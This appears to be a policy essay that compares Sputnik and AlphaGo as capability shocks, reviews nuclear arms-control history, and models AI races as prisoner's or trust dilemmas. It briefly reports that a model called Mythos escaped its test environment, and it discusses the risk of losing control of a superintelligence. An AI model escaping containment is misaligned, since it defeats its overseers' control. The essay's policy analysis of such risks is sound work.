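States compete for rank as well as safety, because a high rank attracts allies and makes others more willing to follow. Colonies counted towards rank in the nineteenth century, and aircraft carriers and space programmes have counted since. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart attributes much of the European scramble for Africa to this competition. She argues that a state is likely to compete for status after a humiliation, often sacrificing some of its strategic or material interests. If status is the cause, we would expect a country to spend on things of little military or commercial use, and to stop once it had regained its rank.

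The Apollo programme fits both expectations. In May 1961 James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wrote that the United States was behind in "space spectaculars which bestow great prestige", but not in the scientific, commercial or military uses of space. In November 1962 Kennedy told Webb in a taped meeting, "I'm not that interested in space," and said that only the hope of beating the Soviets justified spending so much so fast. He had evidence that the country's standing had suffered, because after Gagarin's flight American officials received polls from Western Europe in which 78 per cent of Britons thought the Soviets led in space and 7 per cent thought the Americans did. In France the figures were 80 and 2. Apollo took 2.2 per cent of federal spending at its peak, against 1 per cent for the wartime atomic bomb project, and it needed much larger rockets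 than any missile did. The landings ended in 1972, after the United States had won.

That was the response to Gagarin in 1961. In the year after Sputnik 1, the government put new money into missiles and science teaching, both of which had uses beyond prestige, and Eisenhower refused to compete for every first in space. Status therefore explains the response to Gagarin much better than the response to Sputnik.

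Injured pride seems a poor explanation for China's AI plan, although signs of it are easy to find. Go is a Chinese game, the authorities blocked the video when Ke Jie played, and the plan's goal for 2030 is a rank. But the champion who lost in 2016 was Korean, and Beijing approved the drafting of a plan ten months before a Chinese champion lost. Lee remembers that people in Beijing's technology district took AlphaGo's victories as "both a challenge and an inspiration", which does not sound like humiliation. A plan motivated by hurt pride would probably contain a showpiece like a Moon landing, but this one deals with farms, hospitals and courts.

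### A reply within reach

Alarm leads to spending only if there is something to buy. In October 1957 the Army had a rocket that could reach orbit, several missile programmes were under way, and the country was rich. The nuclear shelters that the Gaither committee was first asked to study might have saved many lives, but the United States never built them on the proposed scale. Congress responded to the same fear by paying for student loans and a space agency, which were cheaper and more familiar.

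Kennedy needed a reply that could beat the Soviets. He asked about putting a laboratory in space, flying people round the Moon, landing a robot on it and, last, landing a man on it. NASA advised him that only landing a man offered a sure chance of winning. The Soviets had a stronger rocket, but it was not strong enough for a crewed landing, so their head start mattered least there.

China could afford its response because the State Council set targets and left much of the bill to companies, banks and local governments. The response was less clear, since the plan covered nearly everything, but Chinese officials knew roughly what successful AI laboratories were buying. Leech and colleagues attribute the big improvements in AI to more computing power and matching amounts of data, and a government can help firms get both.

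Both countries could afford a reply to some degree, though Apollo shows how loosely "affordable" can be defined. A government that went ahead with a reply it could not pay for would be evidence against this explanation. The United States could pay for Apollo, and a budget official later recalled that no major decision had been made with a clearer understanding of what it involved.

### Proposals already waiting

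Chinese scientists and American generals had wanted money for their projects before anyone took notice of them. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed people in health and transport policy to find out why Congress takes up some issues and neglects others. He described three streams that run separately most of the time:

- In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong.
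- In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, often for years.
- In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the public mood make politicians more or less willing to act.

A big change becomes possible when the three come together in a short-lived "policy window". According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals then are well thought out, technically workable and easy to put into practice. Specialists need to have them ready beforehand because attention moves on quickly. Kingdon called people who push a favourite solution through the window "policy entrepreneurs".

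An event that opens a window is called a "focusing event". In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate the debate, and that interest groups then try to widen or contain the argument. After Sputnik, Lyndon Johnson's hearings widened the argument, while Eisenhower tried to contain it with a calm press conference.

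In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that big events become symbols, and that people give them whatever meaning suits their goals. He no longer thinks that an event settles what the problem is. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, many of whose provisions the political right had wanted for years. The hijackers had exploited weak airport checks and flimsy cockpit doors, but the debate on aviation security spread to a very wide range of older ideas. Birkland thinks an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but can't make a policy by itself.

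Both countries closely fit this description. In 1957 the Air Force had missiles to offer, von Braun had a rocket and Marion Folsom had a plan for science teaching. In China, Robin Li had proposed a China Brain in 2015 and the science ministry was looking for a new mission. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* presents three readings of the 2017 AI plan by the team that translated it: a product of central planning that was "not a moonshot", a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its drafters, and a detailed plan that could take China past the United States. Under the first two readings, the plan had more to do with Chinese officials than with AlphaGo.

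Kingdon also thought that people may dismiss one accident as a fluke but see a trend in two close together. This fits the American case well, because Sputnik 2 followed Sputnik 1 by 30 days, and Eisenhower made his first important appointment four days after the second launch. It fits the Chinese case less well, because the two AlphaGo matches were 14 months apart, and China was well into drafting its AI plan by the second.

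Kingdon built his theory on American politics, where elections and committees matter, so it may not fit a Chinese ministry, which works under different pressures. More seriously, somebody has a proposal ready for almost any subject at almost any time. Having one ready therefore explains well what a government does after a shock, but does little to explain why only some events become shocks. A large programme that nobody had suggested beforehand would count against this explanation. Apollo was not one, since Larson had raised the idea of going to the Moon in 1957.

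### Secrecy

If a rival hides what it has, officials who have to plan for the worst will overestimate it. American analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force, then lowered their forecasts as photographs and test counts came in. Soviet secrecy made the American response larger than the facts justified.

Secrecy played little part in China's response to AlphaGo. DeepMind had published its method, millions of people had watched the games in Seoul, and the American policy reports were public. This shows that a state can speed up even when its rivals' work is public. The American record also suggests that openness doesn't reliably end a race. US intelligence agencies had concluded by September 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

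A Chinese official looking at a newer AI system might know much less about it than one looking at AlphaGo in 2016. Leech and colleagues complain that AI development has since "gone dark", as companies have replaced nearly complete papers with technical notes that omit even the number of parameters.

### The two cases side by side

| Candidate cause | Sputnik and the United States | AlphaGo and China |
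|---|---|---|
| Proof that it could be done | Weak, since engineers already knew | Stronger, but the plan was not about Go |
| Evidence of being behind | Present, though partly imaginary | Present and mostly real |
| Danger in lagging | Present and urgent | Present but slow |
| Humiliation and status | Some in 1957, decisive in 1961 | Likely, but badly timed |
| A reply within reach | Present | Affordable, less clear |
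| Proposals already waiting | Present | Present |
| Secrecy | Present | Mostly absent |

Four causes appear in both columns without serious doubt about timing: the sense of being behind, the danger of lagging, a reply within reach, and proposals already waiting. The danger of lagging seems to matter most, because without it a government can see a gap, have a remedy available and still decide not to act.

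The two events also implied different things. Sputnik implied that an enemy state had a new weapon, so Americans had a specific threat to fear and weapons to count, and most of their early response went into rockets. AlphaGo came from a company and implied a method with many uses. China could not respond with a single machine, and the State Council wrote a plan that covered fields from farming to the courts. It was also unclear whom China was racing, since DeepMind was British, Google was American, and neither had threatened anyone. That may be one reason the plan's drafters looked so closely at what the American government was planning.

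A future demonstration could combine Sputnik's military implications with AlphaGo's display of AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang consider it likely that smaller wars will speed up military competition in AI, because armies will see on the battlefield what the systems can do. They say that such judgements give the direction of an effect, not its size.

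### Demonstrations that started no race

Sputnik and AlphaGo are famous because a race followed. Suppose 20 demonstrations over a century made some country look technologically behind, and two of them set off races. People would write books about those two and point out that both involved surprise, a country that had fallen behind and excited press coverage, even though the other 18 might have had all three.

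Theories of policy change have a similar weakness. Birkland admits that nobody can tell how much attention an event will focus until its effects appear, so calling Sputnik a focusing event partly repeats that people paid attention to it. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and ‘pragmatic engagement’*, on the Obama administration's 2009 opening to Myanmar's military rulers, makes the related point that windows in foreign policy may be harder to use than the success stories imply. The two races aren't independent either, since the people who described AlphaGo's effect on China had Sputnik in mind.

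The best evidence would come from demonstrations that a rival could have answered but did not. Two of these came before the famous ones. Experts could learn nearly as much from the Soviet missile test of August 1957 as from Sputnik, and nearly as much from AlphaGo's defeat of Fan Hui as from its defeat of Lee Sedol, but governments did little after the earlier events. The rival, the technology and the rival's lag were the same each time, so the difference was how many people saw the demonstration and believed it. The comparison is imperfect because the public learned of each earlier event only weeks before the later one, and governments are slow to act.

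There are other examples further afield:

- **Deep Blue, 1997.** IBM's machine beat Kasparov, a Russian, at a game in which Russians took great pride. Russia began no national AI programme to speak of. Handwritten chess rules had little use elsewhere, and Russia was a year from defaulting on its debt.
- **Supersonic airliners.** The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before the British and French Concorde. The United States had been developing its own since 1963, and Congress cut off the money in 1971 after arguments about cost and noise. The rival was an enemy, the lag was plain to see and Boeing had a design ready.
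- **The Moon landing, 1969.** The Soviet Union had lost the most public contest of the period. Its own Moon rocket failed on all four of its launches, its leaders dropped the project, and it concentrated on space stations.
- **Chinese speech recognition.** Allen wrote that Baidu had better-than-human speech recognition a year before any Western firm. The Trump administration's budget of 2017 nevertheless proposed a 10 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation's AI research. American companies were investing heavily, so this was a race without the government more than no race at all.

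Few people in any of these cases thought that coming second was dangerous, which supports the idea that this fear makes a demonstration a shock rather than a curiosity. Apollo is an exception, since Webb and McNamara told Kennedy that the United States was not behind in the military uses of space. Kennedy did fear losing allies and uncommitted countries, and that could count as a danger, but a theory that counts every kind of loss as a danger will fit any race. The list is also short and made up of well-known events. Nobody seems to have collected the demonstrations that rivals noticed and then ignored, which would show how often a shock leads to a race.

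## When has an alarming event led rivals to hold back?

Sputnik led the United States to build more missiles, but it also helped bring about the first long pause in nuclear testing, mainly by changing whom President Eisenhower listened to.

### Sputnik and the science advisers

President Truman created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 but never asked it for advice, and its members came close to resigning together (Rigden 2007, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*). Eisenhower also made little use of them until 15 October 1957, eleven days after Sputnik's launch, when he called them to the White House and asked whether American science was falling behind. The chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, was a friend from Eisenhower's years as president of Columbia University. He told Eisenhower that the Soviets could soon pass the United States and that he needed a science adviser. James Killian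 suggested a committee to support the adviser. By December Eisenhower had an adviser, and the committee, renamed the President's Science Advisory Committee, reported directly to him.

One of the first questions Eisenhower gave it was whether to stop testing nuclear weapons. He had wondered since at least 1955 why the country needed more bombs. But Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, whom he consulted then, all opposed a ban. Teller said halting tests would be "a crime against humanity". Killian, Rabi and the physicist Hans Bethe now told Eisenhower that American weapons were better than Soviet ones and that a ban would preserve that advantage.

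Bethe led a panel on halting nuclear tests, which reported in March 1958. Burr and Montford (2003) summarise its findings in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents. The panel expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of that year. It also concluded that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could catch most cheating, so the Soviet Union could not use secret tests to improve its weapons much, except for small weapons. The advisory committee recommended a halt in principle, with one member dissenting.

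### The moratorium of 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its own nuclear tests. It had just finished a large series and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviets gave up little and the announcement embarrassed the Americans. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, got Khrushchev to agree that experts should first study whether a ban could work.

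The experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two nuclear powers did the same. All three hurried through some last tests before the halt began in November.

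The negotiations for a permanent ban soon got stuck on underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to their latest test data, telling the two apart was much harder than the Geneva experts had thought. The Soviets suspected a trick, but an Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that the mistake went unnoticed for several years, and this secrecy did some of the same damage that Soviet secrecy did in the missile gap.

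By the spring of 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, and to halt those temporarily. They still had to decide how many inspections to allow and how long the halt would last. Then the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2, and the summit where the leaders might have settled these points collapsed. The CIA's historians believe the missile-gap controversy led to that flight. If so, the alarm over Sputnik contributed to the failure of the talks, which the new science advisers had helped to start.

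Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles also hindered a test ban. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviets feared inspectors would expose the exaggeration. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to resume testing since Kennedy took office. Kennedy ordered underground tests within two weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year, according to Kimball and Boese (2003) in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The halt had lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors,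 but after it ended both sides tested more than before.

### The path to the Outer Space Treaty

In early 1957, months before Sputnik, the United States proposed international checks on space rockets. The Soviet Union was about to test its first intercontinental missile and launch its first satellite, and it refused, according to FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*. Eisenhower tried again in his January 1958 letter to the Soviet premier. He wrote that the United States had offered to give up atomic weapons when no other country had them, and that the world now faced a similar choice about space, according to *The Partnership*, a NASA history.

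Lawyers who wrote about space drew the same lesson, that governments should agree on rules before the technology made rivalry inevitable. But for years Moscow would accept limits on the use of space only if the United States also removed its missile bases from other countries, and Washington thought removing them would upset the military balance.

The Soviet Union dropped this demand after the two countries signed a partial test ban in August 1963. The following month its foreign minister said it was ready to ban nuclear weapons from orbit. The Americans said they had no plans to put any there, and in October the United Nations General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep such weapons out of orbit. The Outer Space Treaty, signed on 27 January 1967, bans weapons of mass destruction from orbit and military bases from the Moon. It does not provide for inspecting satellites, but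 American officials thought their tracking systems could detect what the Soviets put up.

*The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, describes a disagreement among historians about whether the treaty restrained anyone. Walter McDougall thought it was "all show and no substance", because nobody wanted to put bombs in orbit when ground-based missiles worked better. The treaty's defenders reply that it made later arms agreements easier to reach. Two days before the signing, the Soviet military successfully tested a weapon designed to travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit, which gives the sceptics some support. The United States and the Soviet Union also went on developing weapons to destroy satellites.

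### How much did Sputnik cause?

Sputnik probably affected the timing of the test moratorium more than the idea of it. The Soviet Union had proposed a test ban in May 1955, and Adlai Stevenson had campaigned for one as the Democratic presidential candidate in 1956. Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, would have put pressure on Eisenhower in 1958 even without Sputnik. But because of Sputnik, he had a committee of scientists he trusted, who could answer Strauss and Teller on technical grounds. Without them, I would not expect him to have offered a moratorium as early as August 1958. Rigden is a biographer of Rabi and may overrate the committee, but a memo in which Strauss complained about the decision is good evidence that Eisenhower had stopped taking his advice.

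Sputnik only partly explains the Outer Space Treaty. The launch made limits on the use of space an urgent subject, but the United States had already proposed them. For the next six years, Soviet successes in space gave Moscow little reason to accept limits, and it agreed to them only after the 1963 test ban.

### Four nuclear alarms

The test ban also grew out of events that frightened people more directly than Sputnik did. The table compares four nuclear cases, one of which led to no agreement.

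| Event | What it showed | Who was alarmed | Time to agreement | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | The American monopoly was over | American officials, then the public | None | None |
| Castle Bravo fallout, March 1954 | A hydrogen bomb could poison people far from the blast | The public in many countries | Over 4 years to the moratorium, over 9 to the treaty | A temporary halt, then the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
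| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | The two powers could stumble into nuclear war | Both leaders and the public | About 8 months to the hotline, 9 to the treaty | A direct link, and no tests in the air, in space or under water |
| India's test, May 1974 | Civilian exports could help a country make a bomb | Governments that sold nuclear technology | Just over 3 years | Conditions on exports |

**The Soviet bomb.** An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, which the Soviet Union had not announced, and Truman told the public in September 1949. American policymakers had not expected a Soviet bomb for several more years. Jacobson and Stein write in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that supporters of new weapons no longer had to show what the weapons were worth, because they could say that the country had to keep ahead.

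The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. Rabi and the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a test by anyone who broke the pledge would probably be detectable. Truman never met the advisers, and on 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the bomb to go ahead.

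Rigden blames scientists' lack of access to Truman. But Teller and Lawrence were scientists too, and they wanted the hydrogen bomb, so a meeting might not have changed Truman's mind. He would have had to accept that the Soviets might get the weapon first if they cheated, and the Soviet test had hurt no Americans.

**Castle Bravo.** Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb led to the test that did most to create the campaign for a test ban. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of eight megatons, but it reached fifteen, about 1,000 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A military study found that the fallout had contaminated about 5,000 square miles heavily enough to endanger life. The fallout reached Marshall Islanders, American servicemen at a weather station, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat,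 the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whom died that September.

The Atomic Energy Commission denied that nuclear testing harmed people's health, although its own studies raised doubts about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from American and Soviet tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

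Foreign opinion also mattered. At a meeting in May 1954, Eisenhower complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1958 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Even so, more than four years passed between Bravo and the moratorium, because Strauss and the Pentagon thought the country needed tests to stay ahead.

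**Cuba.** In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow. It cost almost nothing and did not require either side to give up weapons.

The test ban was harder to agree on. The Americans had once wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Kennedy would now accept six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three, then withdrew the offer. In Moscow that July he said American promises not to spy were like a cat promising to eat the mice but not the bacon. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned the rest, which each side could detect from a distance. They finished in ten days, and on 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain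 and the Soviet Union signed what Jacobson and Stein call the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

The crisis was only one reason for the ban. The Americans had offered much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the proposal already existed, as proposals for missiles and science teaching did in 1957. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests, and both wanted to isolate China, which was close to having a bomb. But Khrushchev had rejected the limited ban before the crisis, and he accepted it nine months after. The crisis probably made both leaders want an agreement of some kind, and the limited ban was one they could reach.

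On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. The next year, seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. By 1977 the group, which became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had 15 members. They had agreed to sell certain nuclear equipment only to buyers who promised not to use it for explosions and who accepted international inspection. Export controls were not a new idea, since another committee of exporters had been working on a list of sensitive items since 1971.

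Pakistan, India's actual rival, did the opposite. It had begun its own bomb programme in 1972, pushed harder after India's test, and exploded its first devices in 1998. The test was a capability shock for Pakistan, while the suppliers saw it as an alarming demonstration. They agreed to restrict their exports, which is easier than restricting what they built for themselves.

### What the agreements had in common

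In the cases that led to agreement, the danger reached the countries that had the technology. Fallout from American tests fell on Americans, and a war over Cuba would have killed both Americans and Soviets. The exporters fit this pattern less well, since India's test hurt none of them, but their own products had gone into the bomb. In 1949, by contrast, the Americans feared what the Soviets would do with a weapon, and having more weapons of their own looked like protection.

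The measures were also narrow, and both sides could check them. Underground tests were harder to check. In December 1961, the United States set off a five-kiloton device in a salt bed in New Mexico. Stations as far away as Japan detected it, and many people took this as proof that monitors could catch any cheating. But Jacobson and Stein report that American scientists, working only from the distant signals, would have placed the explosion about 80 miles underground rather than at 1,200 feet, and would have called it an earthquake. The true site would also have been outside the area open to inspection under the rules the United States was proposing. The treaty avoided this problem by leaving out underground tests.

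Finally, no party had to give up its position. American scientists thought a test ban would preserve their country's lead. State Department analysts guessed in 1958 that the Soviets saw it as an easy way to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Both could have been right, because a ban would hold back countries that had not yet tested. China and France regarded the 1963 treaty as hypocrisy, refused to sign it, and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

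Hiroshima is a good test of these conditions because no event has shown the danger of a technology more plainly. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all atomic energy under an international authority, but the talks failed. None of the conditions held, since the harm had fallen on Japan, the plan covered a whole industry, and the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors and forgo the bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

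The Outer Space Treaty suggests that harm may be the least necessary condition for restraint. No weapon in orbit had hurt anyone. The closest thing to a warning came in July 1962, when radiation from an American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites, including Britain's first. It seems to have been enough that the treaty was narrow, could be checked and required countries to give up little. An alarming event probably helps mainly by prompting leaders to look for such a measure, and does little to create one where none exists.

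These conclusions rest on a few cases from one technology and mostly one pair of rivals, and I drew the conditions from the same cases they explain. A stronger test would be a case in which rivals, after an alarming event, refused an available measure that was narrow, checkable and required them to give up little. The limited test ban nearly qualifies, since Moscow refused it for four years after Bravo had made fallout notorious.

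### The arms race beside the treaties

The test ban reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. The Joint Chiefs supported it only after Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. By common estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

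Kimball and Boese think the treaty weakened the campaign for a full test ban, because it ended the part of the arms race that people could see and most disliked. Diplomats did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty made it harder for new countries to develop weapons because underground tests, which it still allowed, cost much more. Kennedy had hoped for this effect, but India, which had signed the treaty, still tested underground in 1974.

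### Would AI meet the conditions?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that rivals will find AI harder to limit than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He treats AI development as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. His article is a preliminary working paper, written with help from AI systems, and has not been peer reviewed. He compares AI with earlier weapons on eight points and finds AI worse on every one. The last column compares his claims about nuclear weapons with the cases above.

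| Point | Nuclear weapons, for Dasdan | AI, for Dasdan | The nuclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, but only military | Extreme, military and economic | Agreements left the most valuable weapons alone |
| Civilian and military uses | Separable | Inseparable | India used a civilian reactor to make a bomb |
| Checking | Possible, through materials | Impossible, since software is hidden | Negotiators left out what they could not check |
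| Reputation | Stigma | Prestige | Much of the stigma came after Bravo |
| Cost of entry | Very high | Low and falling | Three countries could settle the test ban |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Underground tests replaced tests in the air |
| Time available | Decades | Years | Nine months to over nine years from alarm to treaty |
| Motives | Military | Military and economic | Exporters agreed despite competing for sales |

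Dasdan compares whole technologies, but none of the successful agreements limited a whole technology. In 1963, negotiators took ten days to agree a ban on one way of testing nuclear weapons, though nobody could have negotiated an end to the weapons themselves. For AI, it is more useful to ask whether some single activity is dangerous to its owners, visible to outsiders and easy to give up. Some researchers whom Dasdan cites argue that the most workable check would be to track the advanced chips used to train large models. Dasdan doubts that this would work for long, because better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed. That objection is serious, but a measure that works for ten years could still be worth having.

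His arguments about the number of parties and about money are stronger. Only three countries had to agree on the test ban, and its two main holdouts could not undo it. Many companies and several countries can build advanced AI, and some of them release their models for anyone to copy. No company lost its main product when tests in the atmosphere stopped. The nuclear exporters had commercial interests at stake, but they gave up only some sales.

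Dasdan's main evidence that rivalry overwhelms restraint is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is a poor test, because countries at war have far less reason to hold back than rivals at peace. He also predicts that voluntary pauses in AI development will either never happen or collapse quickly. The nuclear test moratorium was voluntary and had no inspectors, yet it lasted almost three years. It did eventually collapse, and by then the Soviet Union had prepared a large series of tests.

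## How would an alarming AI demonstration differ?

Capability shocks such as Sputnik and AlphaGo gave a rival government evidence that someone else was ahead, which raised the value of leading. An alarming AI demonstration would give every government, including the builder's own, evidence that the technology can hurt its builders, which would raise the expected harm from building it. The same event can do both. There was reason to want a model like Mythos because it was good at finding security holes, and reason to fear one because it escaped its test environment.

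Whether a government then races or holds back depends on which change is larger and what it expects its rival to do. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### Two states, two choices

Suppose two states each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race for a powerful AI system or hold back. If neither races, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains *W* and the other loses *L*. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses *c* in wasted effort.

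Racing can also cause a disaster, such as losing control of the system. A disaster costs each state *D*, whether or not that state was racing. Its probability is *p1* if one state races and *p2* if both do. One state's expected score is therefore:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −*L* − *p1*·*D* |
| **Race** | *W* − *p1*·*D* | −*c* − *p2*·*D* |

Comparing the two entries in each column shows when racing is better. If the rival holds back, the condition is *W* > *p1*·*D*. If the rival races, it is *L* − *c* > (*p2* − *p1*)·*D*. The second condition counts only the added danger, because a state that holds back still suffers if its rival's system causes a disaster.

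Let *c* be 2 and *D* be 100 throughout. In the baseline case, *W* and *L* are both 10, and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if one state races and 3 per cent if both do. A lone racer then scores 10 − 2 = 8, the state left behind scores −10 − 2 = −12, and two racers score −2 − 3 = −5 each. Each state does better by racing, whether the other holds back (8 against 0) or races (−5 against −12). This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states race and get −5 although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither raced.

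Here are the baseline and four variations. Each state scores 0 in every case if both hold back.

| Case | *W* and *L* | *p1* | *p2* | Racing alone | Left behind | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 8 | −12 | −5 |
| Capability shock | 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 18 | −22 | −5 |
| Alarm | 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −10 | −30 | −27 |
| Alarm, greater added danger | 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −10 | −30 | −37 |
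| Alarm, larger prize | 30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 10 | −50 | −27 |

The next table gives the points a state gains by racing instead of holding back.

| Case | If the other holds back | If the other races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +8 | +7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Capability shock | +18 | +17 | Prisoner's dilemma, with a stronger pull to race |
| Alarm | −10 | +3 | Trust dilemma |
| Alarm, greater added danger | −10 | −7 | Both hold back |
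| Alarm, larger prize | +10 | +23 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The capability shock doubles the value of leading and doesn't change the danger. Both states would have raced anyway, but racing is now worth more than twice as much to them, so they would presumably spend more on it. This resembles what happened after Sputnik and AlphaGo, when governments expanded work they had already begun.

After the alarm, a state does worse by racing alone, because the expected loss of 20 exceeds the gain of 10. But if its rival races, a state that holds back bears most of the danger and also loses the lead, so it prefers to race too. This is a **trust dilemma**, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, racing changes its expected score by −10*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which is negative once *q* is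 above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. The state needs little trust in this example, but it would need more if being left behind were worse. With *L* at 20 and *W* still at 10, the threshold rises to about 57 per cent.

In the fourth case, a second racer adds so much danger that each state does better to hold back whatever its rival does. This might happen if competition led both states to skip safety tests. But if one escaped system is enough to cause a disaster, a second racer adds little danger, so an alarm of this kind would be rare.

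The last case combines the original alarm with a prize three times as large. Winning is now worth more than the expected loss, so the prisoner's dilemma returns, and two racers end up much worse off than in the baseline. Any prize above 20 would have the same effect. This may be the most realistic case for AI, because the abilities that make a system frightening often make it valuable too. For example, an AI that could break into any network would be dangerous if it escaped, but it would also be useful as a weapon.

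The model leaves out a lot. Each state chooses once, whereas real states could watch each other for years and respond. The model's states can only race or hold back, although the nuclear rivals mostly agreed on partial measures. The states are equal, know all the payoffs and agree about the danger. The model has no companies, elections or third countries, and neither state can attack the other, steal its system or make a binding promise. Published models fill some of these gaps.

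### The race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma

People who defend racing often argue, as in the baseline case, that if their side doesn't build the technology, the other side will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as an example, and disputes that the race has this form.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest case that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma even without a frightening event. They assume, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care most about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race is dangerous at each stage.

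A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the system was finished. If the rival could steal the research, it would keep up, and the leader would have gained little. A system able to beat every army and every other AI would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. The few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

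Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed payoffs, read in the usual order, give the 2 to the state that holds back, but that would contradict their definition of a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that the other will. But the numbers illustrate their conclusion and don't prove it. A strategist who thought world domination was worth far more than the status quo would replace the 2 with 20, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

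They also describe how a state that cares only about its own survival could end up building the system. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as being as bad as extinction, whether or not China can control it. Building is then the smaller risk. But if an agreement with inspections and satellite pictures convinced Washington that the chance of China building one was 5 per cent, the same reasoning would favour holding back.

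Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement need not be perfect. They expect satellites to see the huge data centres that a superintelligence project needs, but concede that this would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites. Inspectors may also learn secrets unrelated to the agreement, as Khrushchev feared they would in the test-ban talks. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general is too widely used to control in this way, but that states could keep a superintelligence project separate from their other military computers.

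Their argument is weakest where they assume that leaders already understand the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have never experienced it. A leader who does that will reason as in the baseline case, whatever the true odds. An alarming demonstration could change such a leader's mind, which is probably the best reason to expect a demonstration to matter.

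### A leader and a follower

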